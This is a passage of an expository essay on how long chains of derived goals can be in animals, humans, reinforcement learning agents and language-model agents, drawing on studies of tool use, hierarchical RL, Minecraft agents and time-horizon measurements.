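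Inherited tendencies also help. A young squirrel doesn't know how to open a nut, but it mostly tries biting, turning and prying. If an animal considers only half of its possible actions at each step, the number of four-step sequences falls to a sixteenth. Such tendencies can be very specific. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, can hide 30,000 seeds in a season and remember for months where they are, yet it can't remember the colour of a light for much more than a minute. Its seed storing therefore doesn't suggest that it could hold an equally long chain of unfamiliar goals in mind.

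### Tools that fetch other tools

Tool use is better evidence of long chains, because an animal that fetches one tool with another gets nothing to eat until the last step. In the 1910s, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched a chimpanzee called Sultan use a short stick to pull in a longer one, then use the longer one to reach some fruit.

New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, can also use one tool to get another. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous metatool use by New Caledonian crows*, gave seven crows a short stick, meat too deep to reach with it, and a longer stick behind bars. Six first tried to get the longer stick with the short one, and four got the meat on the first trial.

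Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive processes associated with sequential tool use in New Caledonian crows*, extended the task to three tools. Five of seven crows used tools in sequence, and four repeatedly solved the three-tool version. In that version, a crow wants the longest tool to get the food and the middle tool to get the longest one. The chain length is therefore 2, or 3 if one also counts picking up the first tool, which is available from the start.

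In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* (2012), Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes used up to three tools in sequence, and up to five when the researchers made the longest tool harder to get. If each tool served to fetch the next, five tools form a chain of length 4, or 5 counting the first tool.

These are the longest chains described so far in this section, but the animals may not have planned them. Previous experience with the separate steps improved the crows' performance, and Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of human-like planning. A long stick that has often brought food could have a cached value, which would make it worth fetching just as a poker chip is. Enquist and colleagues argue that such learning, together with inherited tendencies, could explain most or all efficient behaviour in animals, including tool use. But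 four of Wimpenny's crows used tools in sequence on their first trial, so they did not need to practise the complete sequence. That is consistent with either planning or cached values if the animal already knows what long sticks are good for.

### How far people look ahead

Most studies of human planning measure depth by counting actions. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that chess masters didn't seem to look much further ahead than weaker players, and researchers have argued ever since about whether experts plan more deeply.

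In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game in which two players compete to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They built a computer model that searches through promising moves and the replies to them, with occasional oversights, and fitted it to each player's choices. The model also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked. In both laboratory experiments and a large set of games from a mobile app, more experienced players planned more moves ahead.

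Depth in this study is the number of future moves in the fitted model, including the opponent's, which the researchers inferred from behaviour. It can be much larger than the chain length. A player may imagine six moves that contain only two links, such as forcing the opponent to block one row in order to gain a square, then using that square to complete another row.

People also skip branches of a plan that could have been useful. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) had volunteers plan short routes between states, winning or losing money at each step. The volunteers divided the problem into smaller parts efficiently, but they tended to stop considering a route as soon as it involved a large loss, even when this led to worse choices. A person who plans like this may reject a training course because of its fee, without properly considering the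 wages that would follow.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, studied where people divide a task. They showed 806 participants networks of connected places and asked about the subgoals they would use to get from one place to another. People tended to pick places that lie on many of the shortest routes, as a traveller might plan a journey around a central station. This makes planning easier, because the traveller can first work out how to reach the station and then how to continue from there.

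The nesting depth here is 2, since a journey divides into stretches and each stretch into moves. The experiment studied how people choose subgoals, so it doesn't show how many times they can divide a task before they lose track.

Interviews come closest to measuring chain length in people. In laddering, a market research method that Reynolds and Gutman described in 1988, the interviewer asks why something matters to a person, then why that answer matters, and so on until the person has no further reason. A courier might say that a bicycle matters for the job, the job for money, and the money for food. But a persistent interviewer can encourage people to invent reasons, and even a sincere answer doesn't prove that the courier would give up the bicycle if it were no longer useful for the job.

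### Stone tools

Stone tools are a record of how human tasks grew more complex, though archaeologists have to reconstruct the tasks from what remains. *Stone toolmaking and the evolution of human culture and cognition* (Stout, 2011) diagrams toolmaking methods as hierarchies of goals and actions. To make a simple flake, a toolmaker finds suitable stones, picks a spot on one and strikes it with another. To make a thin, late form of handaxe, the toolmaker often has to prepare the edge before each important blow, so that a long, flat flake comes off. In Stout's diagrams, later methods generally have more levels than earlier ones.

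He counts nesting depth, but some of his levels also contain links. Choosing a spot and striking it are parts of removing a flake, while preparing the edge is a means of getting the right flake. The number of levels also depends on how finely the archaeologist divides the work, and a practised toolmaker may do several of these steps without thinking of them as separate goals.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, counted the distinct steps in making a tool, such as preparing an edge or removing a particular kind of flake. They counted each kind of action once, so ten similar blows were one step. The tools they used for comparison, made by other primates, inexperienced people or random flaking, took one to six steps.

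| Period | Distinct steps |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that after about 600,000 years ago, people were building on knowledge from earlier generations, because toolmaking methods had become too complex for one person to invent. The longest methods had three times as many steps as the most complex comparison case, but their chains did not necessarily have three times as many links. Eighteen steps can all go into shaping one tool, and that tool may be only one link from the meat it cuts.

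### What language, writing and institutions add

Language lets people adopt a goal without having experienced what it leads to. Sharpe's rats needed repeated experience before they worked for a sound, and Wolfe's chimpanzees had to learn what the chips could be exchanged for. Someone who hears that a courier firm hires only trained people can start looking for a course the same day, and a friend can describe the whole chain in one sentence.

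Some experimental evidence suggests that language helps people pass on such methods. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had 184 adults learn to make simple stone flakes and pass the skill on to others. Teaching improved the results, and spoken teaching improved them most, while watching someone else brought no clear benefit over examining finished flakes. But Putt, Woods and Franciscus (2014), in *The role of verbal interaction during experimental bifacial stone tool manufacture*, found that beginners given spoken instruction made no better handaxes than beginners whose teacher stayed silent. Both experiments measured how well people learned a craft, but neither varied the number of links between the craft and its purpose.

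Writing could lengthen chains by reducing what people have to remember. A person who writes down why they are taking a course, what it will cost and which firms accept it can concentrate on this week's lessons and return to the reasons later. This seems plausible because memory limits how many levels a plan can have, but few studies have directly compared how many links people can follow with and without notes.

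Institutions make individual links more reliable. An employment contract makes work more likely to lead to wages, and a recognised certificate makes training more likely to lead to a job. By the earlier calculation, more reliable links should make longer chains worthwhile, but no one appears to have measured how a real institution affects the length of people's chains.

Institutions also divide long chains between people. A miner digs ore for a wage, a factory buys the metal to make bicycle parts it can sell, and a courier buys a bicycle to earn money for food. Many steps lead from the ore to the courier's dinner, but each person needs only a few links to explain what they are doing. A society can therefore carry out very long chains even if none of its members has goals much deeper than money, a job and training. The complexity of a society's products is poor evidence of how deep any one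 person's goals go.

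## How many levels reinforcement learning agents form

Designers can build several levels of goals into a reinforcement learning agent, or the levels can emerge during training. Built-in hierarchies rarely have more than three levels. Some agents also develop internal plans on their own, but so far the evidence supports only short chains of subgoals.

### Levels that designers build in

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the options framework. An option is a routine, such as going to the depot, that an agent can choose as if it were one action. It consists of a rule for where the routine can start, a policy for carrying it out and a rule for when it ends. An option can call other options, so in principle an agent could nest them to any depth.

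Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with a higher policy that chooses goals and a lower policy that tries to reach them. It repeats three steps:

1. The higher policy looks at the present state and picks a goal.
2. The lower policy acts until it reaches the goal or the game ends. A separate part of the program, the internal critic, gives it a reward if it succeeds.
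3. The higher policy receives whatever reward the task itself paid in the meantime, and picks the next goal.

In one test, six states lie in a row and the agent starts in the second. The game ends when the agent reaches the first state, where the reward is 1 if it has already visited the sixth and 0.01 if it hasn't. Moves to the left always work, but half of all moves to the right take the agent left instead. An ordinary learner learned to go straight to the first state. The two-level agent learned to choose the fourth, fifth or sixth state as its goal and averaged a reward of about 0.13 per game. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state in only one game in five.

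The researchers had specified that any of the six states could be a goal, so the agent only had to learn which ones were worth choosing. In designs of this kind, the lower policy gets a reward for reaching the goal whether or not the goal is useful. Each goal is therefore terminal for the lower policy considered alone, and only the higher policy connects the goal with the reward for the whole task.

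### Why levels are hard to train together

While a lower policy is still learning, the results of the higher policy's choices keep changing, so what the higher policy has learned can become wrong. Suppose a dispatcher sends a new courier to the station, but the courier gets lost and ends up at the market. The dispatcher might conclude that the instruction "station" is a good way to get someone to the market, which stops being true once the courier knows the city better. With three levels, the top policy depends on two others that are both changing.

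Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, dealt with this by training each level as if the levels below were already perfect. If the higher policy sets state A as the subgoal and the lower one reaches state B instead, the program records B as the subgoal. The record stays correct however much the lower policy improves later.

The method also needs two other kinds of record. An agent rarely reaches its real goal early in training, so the program stores copies of its experience in which a state it did reach counts as the goal. The program sometimes tests a subgoal with the lower policies exactly as they are and penalises the higher policy if they fail, because the agent would otherwise learn nothing about subgoals that are too far away.

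Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on grid mazes and simulated robots. In the three-level version, the top policy sets a state for the middle policy to reach, the middle policy sets a nearer state for the bottom policy, and the bottom policy moves the robot's joints. Three-level agents did better than two-level agents in every task, and two-level agents did better than one-level agents. The researchers describe their agent as the first to learn three levels at the same time in tasks where positions and movements vary continuously.

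The user set the number of levels, so the experiment shows how many the method could use but not how many an agent would form unprompted. The number of levels also measures nesting depth rather than chain length. Each level has a limited number of attempts. With a limit of ten, three levels can cover 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 actions, although no policy has to make more than ten decisions in a row.

### Where the benefit comes from

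An agent that can observe everything relevant to its task doesn't strictly need a hierarchy, because a single policy that decides at every step can be just as good. But in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested agents on four difficult tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, such as pushing a block through a maze. Agents with two levels did well, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. The researchers then tried to find out what the agents without a hierarchy were missing.

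One possibility was that a policy learns more easily if it chooses places to go instead of joint movements. To test this, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent with 30% of its data taken from a two-level agent's experience. The ordinary agent did about as well as the two-level one in three of the four tasks and slightly worse in the other. It also needed to learn from the rewards of several steps at once, which doesn't require a hierarchy.

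The two-level agents' main advantage was therefore better exploration. An agent that picks a new direction at every step will typically be about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps, but one that keeps each direction for ten steps will be about 32 steps away. A higher policy that sets a new goal only every ten steps has the same effect.

Nachum and colleagues reproduced the performance of two-level agents without a hierarchy in two ways. In the first, they trained five ordinary agents and switched between them at random every few steps. In the second, they alternated between an agent that sought the reward and another that headed for random places. Each method matched the two-level agents in all but one of the tasks.

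So a task doesn't necessarily need two levels of goals just because a two-level agent can solve it and an ordinary agent can't. This conclusion applies to the study's tasks and agent designs, and those designs all had exactly two levels. The third level in Levy and colleagues' agent may have helped for some other reason, but they didn't compare that agent with a single-level one that explored equally well.

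### Programs that look for subgoals repeatedly

Some programs have no fixed number of levels. They find a subgoal, then a subgoal of that subgoal, and so on. In skill chaining, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, an agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal. It then treats the states from which that skill works as its next goal and learns a skill for reaching them.

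Levy and colleagues describe this method as having two levels, while Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, count it among the few methods with no limit on depth. Both descriptions are reasonable because the chain of skills can be as long as necessary, but each skill divides directly into actions.

Demin and Ponomaryov's program learns rules that a person can read. They tested it on a 25-by-25 grid with several types of item. The agent could pick up a type 2 item only after a type 1 item, and a type 3 item only after a type 2 item. The only goal they gave it was to pick up an item of the last type.

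At first, the agent learns that moving onto an item of type 3 sometimes picks it up but often doesn't. The program searches its record for an earlier achievement that would make this rule more reliable, and finds that the rule works when the agent has already picked up an item of type 2. It makes picking up a type 2 item a subgoal, then looks for that subgoal's own subgoals in the same way. The program keeps a new subgoal only if it raises the success rate by a set amount (0.2 in the experiments).

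With three types of item, an agent that could discover only one subgoal did much worse than one without a limit. The chain length is 2 because type 1 serves type 2, which serves type 3. The result is small but unusually clear because nothing rewarded the agent for the first two items. The agent still had to reach its final goal by chance first, and it began with 2,000 random actions.

In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity* (2024), Cheng and Brown trained a neural network to replace a distant goal with a nearer one. The agent first wandered at random. They then removed the loops from its path and trained the network to output places along what was left. Applying the network repeatedly to its own output can bring the goal closer until it is within reach of a simple one-step policy.

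The standalone version of this agent learned to navigate a 19-by-19 maze better than the standard learning method did. Cheng and Brown limited it to three reductions for each action. If every suggestion lay exactly halfway to the goal, three would be enough for a goal eight steps away. The agent considers twelve suggestions at a time, and for more distant goals it relies on some of them being nearer than halfway. If none is near enough, it makes a more or less random move and tries again.

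A task can have more subgoals without having more levels. *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021) describes a robot that has to put several objects in their places. It learns which objects affect which others and orders its subgoals accordingly, arranging the objects first and its own arm last. This avoids conflicts like the Sussman anomaly, where achieving one goal undoes another. However many objects there are, the task divides once into subgoals, and each subgoal divides into movements.

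The table shows the most subgoals that stood between the final goal and the agent's actions.

| Agent | Subgoals | What the number counts | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 1 | Nesting | The two-level design |
| Levy and colleagues | 2 | Nesting | The number of levels the researchers chose |
| Demin and Ponomaryov | 2 | Links | The number of item types in the test |
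| Cheng and Brown | 3 | Successive points on a route | A limit on reductions |

The numbers are similar, but three of the four limits came from the researchers' settings or tests, so those three don't show where the methods would stop working.

### Collecting a diamond in Minecraft

Collecting a diamond in the computer game Minecraft requires a much longer chain of subgoals. The player must first make an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, and so on back to cutting wood. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their agent Dreamer had learned to collect diamonds without human examples. Dreamer learns a world model and practises in futures that the model generates.

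The longest path through the required items has nine links:

| Item | What it is for | Links from the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Mining the diamond | 1 |
| Iron ingots | Making the iron pickaxe | 2 |
| Iron ore | Making ingots | 3 |
| Stone pickaxe | Mining iron ore | 4 |
| Cobblestone | Making the stone pickaxe | 5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Mining cobblestone | 6 |
| Sticks | Making the wooden pickaxe | 7 |
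| Planks | Making sticks | 8 |
| Logs | Making planks | 9 |

The player also needs a crafting table to make the pickaxes and a furnace to turn ore into ingots.

The researchers gave Dreamer a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items in a game, including the crafting table, the furnace and the diamond. A log earned the same reward as a diamond, so the agent had a reason to get logs even if it had not learned that they eventually lead to diamonds. Its behavior therefore does not show that it formed a chain of nine derived goals.

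The logs probably also gained value as a means to later items, since they made eleven more rewards possible. But the agent would have collected them even without that added value, so its success doesn't show how much the later items contributed.

The agent had to collect some items that earned no reward themselves. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots and each ingot takes one piece of ore, but only the first ore and the first ingot brought a reward. The second piece of ore was useful only for the second ingot, which was useful only for the pickaxe, so the agent had to complete two unrewarded links in the chain. Even this doesn't prove that it valued the extra ore for the sake of the pickaxe, because it may just have learned to mine any iron ore it saw.

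Dreamer 4, a successor from later in 2025, learned to collect diamonds from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game. Those recordings already contained the right order of steps. A better test of whether an agent can derive a long chain would reward it only for the diamond and use an agent that had never seen anyone else get one. Such an agent would almost never find its first diamond by chance. Rewarding the intermediate items solves this problem but makes it harder to tell what the agent has derived for itself.

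### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has a derived goal, so some researchers examine the network's internal workings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent had no separate world model, and nobody had designed it to plan.

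The researchers tested whether the agent's internal activity contained a plan. Using that activity, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, for each square of the board to predict from which direction, if at all, the agent would next step onto the square, and in which direction, if at all, it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so the agent's network had already computed much of what the agent would do later.

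When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. The paths changed as the network computed. In one example, the network began with an obvious route for a box, then dropped it because it was blocked and built a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. The network built some parts of the plan forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets.

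A probe can detect information that a network contains but doesn't use. The researchers therefore changed the network's representation of the plan directly and found that they could steer the agent into making and carrying out a different plan. These plans also appeared during training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before acting. These results are good evidence that the agent plans.

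They are weaker evidence about the number of links. To push a box left, the agent has to stand to the right of it, and it may first have to move another box out of the way. Moving that other box would then be two links from the push. The arrows show that the agent expects to do all these things, but not that it represents one as a means to another. The most suggestive observation is that parts of the plan grow backwards from the targets, as they would in means-ends analysis, but Bush and colleagues based this on examples and did not count links.

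In the usual version of Sokoban for reinforcement learning, the agent gets a small reward for each box it pushes onto a target and a larger one for finishing the puzzle. Getting a single box to its target is therefore a rewarded milestone, like collecting a log in Minecraft. Walking around a box to get behind it earns no reward, so it is a better candidate for a derived goal.

### Subgoals learned by imitation

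A network can also develop representations of subgoals without receiving any rewards. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents. The experts either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and had to visit coloured places in a particular order. The training data contained the experts' observations and actions, but not their goals.

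On the grid, the researchers could use a probe to read from the network's activity where the expert was heading, and the probe's predictions became more confident as the expert moved. The network had apparently learned to work out the destination in order to predict the next step well.

The researchers then made the network head for a colour they chose by changing its activity. By making these changes one after another, they got it to complete longer sequences in new orders. The changes worked best near the middle of the network, even though the probe could still read the destination in later layers.

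At this stage, the researchers still chose the colours. They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to make such changes without labels for the subgoals. It learned to keep one change in place until the agent reached a subgoal and then switch to another. Its switches matched the experts' changes of destination almost exactly. This worked only if the original network stayed fixed. When both networks learned together, the metacontroller usually switched just once, at the beginning.

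Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on new tasks that gave a single reward for completing the whole sequence. The original network would succeed by chance in only about one in a million attempts, and standard training failed because rewards were so rare. When the agent instead learned to choose between the metacontroller's larger steps, it reached a high success rate.

Larger steps help here, as planning in outline does, by reducing the number of sequences to try. If an agent has to make four visits, each to one of eight colours and each taking 20 moves, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences of colours. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 10⁴⁸ sequences of moves.

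In one comparison, the metacontroller had to choose again at every step. That version also succeeded fairly often at first, but it didn't improve. So besides helping exploration, keeping each choice in place for longer seems to have made it easier to learn which choices had earned the reward. This differs from what Nachum and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks here gave a reward only for a complete sequence.

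The experiment produced one layer of subgoals above the basic movements. These subgoals are closer to parts of a task than to links in a chain. The task requires going to the blue square and then the red one, but going to the blue square doesn't make it possible to go to the red one in the way that a key makes it possible to open a door. The network also first learned about these destinations by predicting other agents, rather than by deriving them from a goal of its own.

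### What would show that a goal is derived

Suppose a trained agent always collects wood, then stone, then iron, then a diamond. It may pursue wood as a means to the diamond, or it may have learned to treat finishing each step as the signal to start the next. To tell these apart, researchers first have to train the agent without a separate reward for wood. They could then look for a representation of wood as a goal in the agent's internal activity before it starts collecting any, and check whether changing this representation changes what the agent does.

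Those checks would show that the agent has wood as a goal, but not what the wood is for. Finding that out requires changing the parent goal, for example by giving the agent an iron pickaxe at the start. If it wanted wood only for tools, it should then ignore the trees and look for diamonds. If it was following a fixed order, it would still start by cutting wood, much as some trained agents keep collecting keys that no longer open anything.

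The situation has to be new to the agent. If it often started with an iron pickaxe during training, it may simply have learned not to cut wood when it has one. As in the devaluation test, the agent should change its behaviour before it can learn from the new results.

A more direct test would change the parent goal inside the network. In a fixed sequence, each step triggers the next, so changing a later step should not affect earlier ones. In a chain of derived goals, later goals also influence the earlier steps. If researchers replaced the agent's internal goal of getting iron with one of getting sand, which it can dig by hand, it should stop trying to get the stone pickaxe and the cobblestone for making it.

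Repeating this further up the chain would also measure the chain's length. If replacing the diamond with another goal removed the goal of getting iron, and with it the goals of getting a stone pickaxe and cobblestone, those goals would depend on the diamond through several links. If only the nearest goal changed, the agent's chain would be much shorter than the game's.

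## How long a chain language-model agents can carry

Language-model agents now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day, and a system that checked every step has made more than a million moves in a row without an error. These figures measure human time and actions, not the number of "in order to" links in a chain. The clearest evidence that agents derive goals nobody gave them comes from chains of only one or two links.

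### Goals in the form of text

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Each time, the model writes a request, for example to open a web page, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

For a language-model agent, a derived goal can be a line of text. Suppose a client asks an agent to enrol them on a courier training course. The application form requires a scan of an identity card, so the agent writes "ask client for identity card" on its task list. The scan is needed for the form, and the form is needed for the enrolment, so the chain length is 2. The line stays in the text the model reads, so it can influence what the agent does until the scan arrives.

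An agent may not pursue a goal for the reason it writes down. The model that kept fetching a key after researchers had removed the door could have written a sensible-looking plan for fetching it. Researchers could test whether the agent asks for the identity card only because the form requires it, by removing that requirement and checking whether the agent still asks.

An agent can also lose the reason for a goal. When the text grows too long for the model, some scaffolds replace the older part with a summary. If the summary keeps the line about the identity card but leaves out the form, the agent is much like an animal with a cached value. It will keep asking for the card, but it can't tell when the card has stopped being useful.

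### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task these agents can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

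METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays experienced professionals to attempt most of them. It then runs each agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

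The 50% and 80% horizons can differ widely. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A year later, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 and a half hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five therefore gained much less that year than the 50% figures suggest. The two models were measured on different versions of the test, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its larger set of tasks, most of the new figures were within the old margins of error.

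METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

This makes the time horizon a better guide to chain length than the number of actions, but time horizon and chain length can still differ greatly. For example, a day of debugging may consist of forty fixes that all directly serve the goal of making the program run.

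### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) uses Opus 4.6 to explain the problem. METR had by then estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contains few very long tasks, and for many of those METR has only guessed how long a person would need. The model also completed so many tasks that the remaining ones could hardly distinguish it from a better model.

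Horizon estimates for recent models also depend more on the statistical analysis. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its statistical model cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on those of older models.

Errors in the times measured for people affect all the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

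Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore progress from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

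METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

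Figures from everyday research work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on their own in 46% of internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that agents can handle.

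Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply benchmark horizons to ordinary jobs. It is weaker evidence that agents lose track of long chains, because real tasks also tend to have vaguer instructions and less obvious success criteria. The type of work made a large difference at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

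### What the decline in success reveals

Agents succeed less often at longer tasks, and one explanation is that longer tasks contain more steps at which they can fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest version, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

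This model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks that the agent must all complete, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The model also implies that an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks about one seventieth as long as its 50% horizon.

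Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve in which a parameter k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model and around 0.6 for most. For people, k was about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on very long tasks than the models' does.

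But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't reveal how the failure rate changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in a footnote. For example, an agent with a half-life of three hours on half of the tasks and 20 minutes on the other half will succeed at 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that fitted the 46% would predict only 21% for two-hour tasks, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

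Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls as the agent progresses, the two-hour run is more likely to succeed than the pair, and if the rate rises, it is less likely to.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in the older version of METR's benchmark, the results were evidence against a falling rate. In the newer version, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The results could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of how hard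 a task is for an agent.

METR's figures suggest that an agent's chance of success varies greatly between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

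The earlier formula for the longest chain worth starting needs the chance that each link succeeds, which can't be worked out from a time horizon. An agent that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks a particular skill or piece of knowledge, since it would sometimes succeed if its links were merely unreliable.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

Experiments that lengthen one simple task avoid this mixture. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. Because the models were given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the list of words), any failure was one of execution.

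As with the unreliable links discussed earlier, small differences in accuracy per step have large effects over many steps. A model that was 99% accurate on every step and never corrected a mistake would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it would have the same chance of completing about 693.

The models did worse than this. Most were almost perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without first reasoning in writing, even the best model in the first group tested had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

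Sinha and colleagues found two causes of the drop in accuracy over many turns. They edited the record of a model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text alone was a problem. This effect almost disappeared in the largest models. Adding wrong answers to the record lowered accuracy further, including in larger models. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after reading its own.

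When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if all their earlier answers were wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the text helped models that didn't reason this way.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. Without it, even very large models failed to add more than six numbers at once. The table shows how many numbers some reasoning models from 2025 could add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time.

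| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

None of these models had to derive a goal, because the list gave each next step. They never had to work out why a step was useful or what it made possible.

Order matters more in a 32-step exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because an agent can attempt many of the steps only after completing earlier ones. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and 22 on average. These are counts of dependent steps, some of which may be parts of a larger step rather than means to the next one.

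### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a single model asked for the whole solution was reliable only up to five or six discs.

The MAKER system makes a new call to the model for every move. Each call includes the overall strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. The model therefore never reads a long record of its own earlier work, which prevents self-conditioning across moves.

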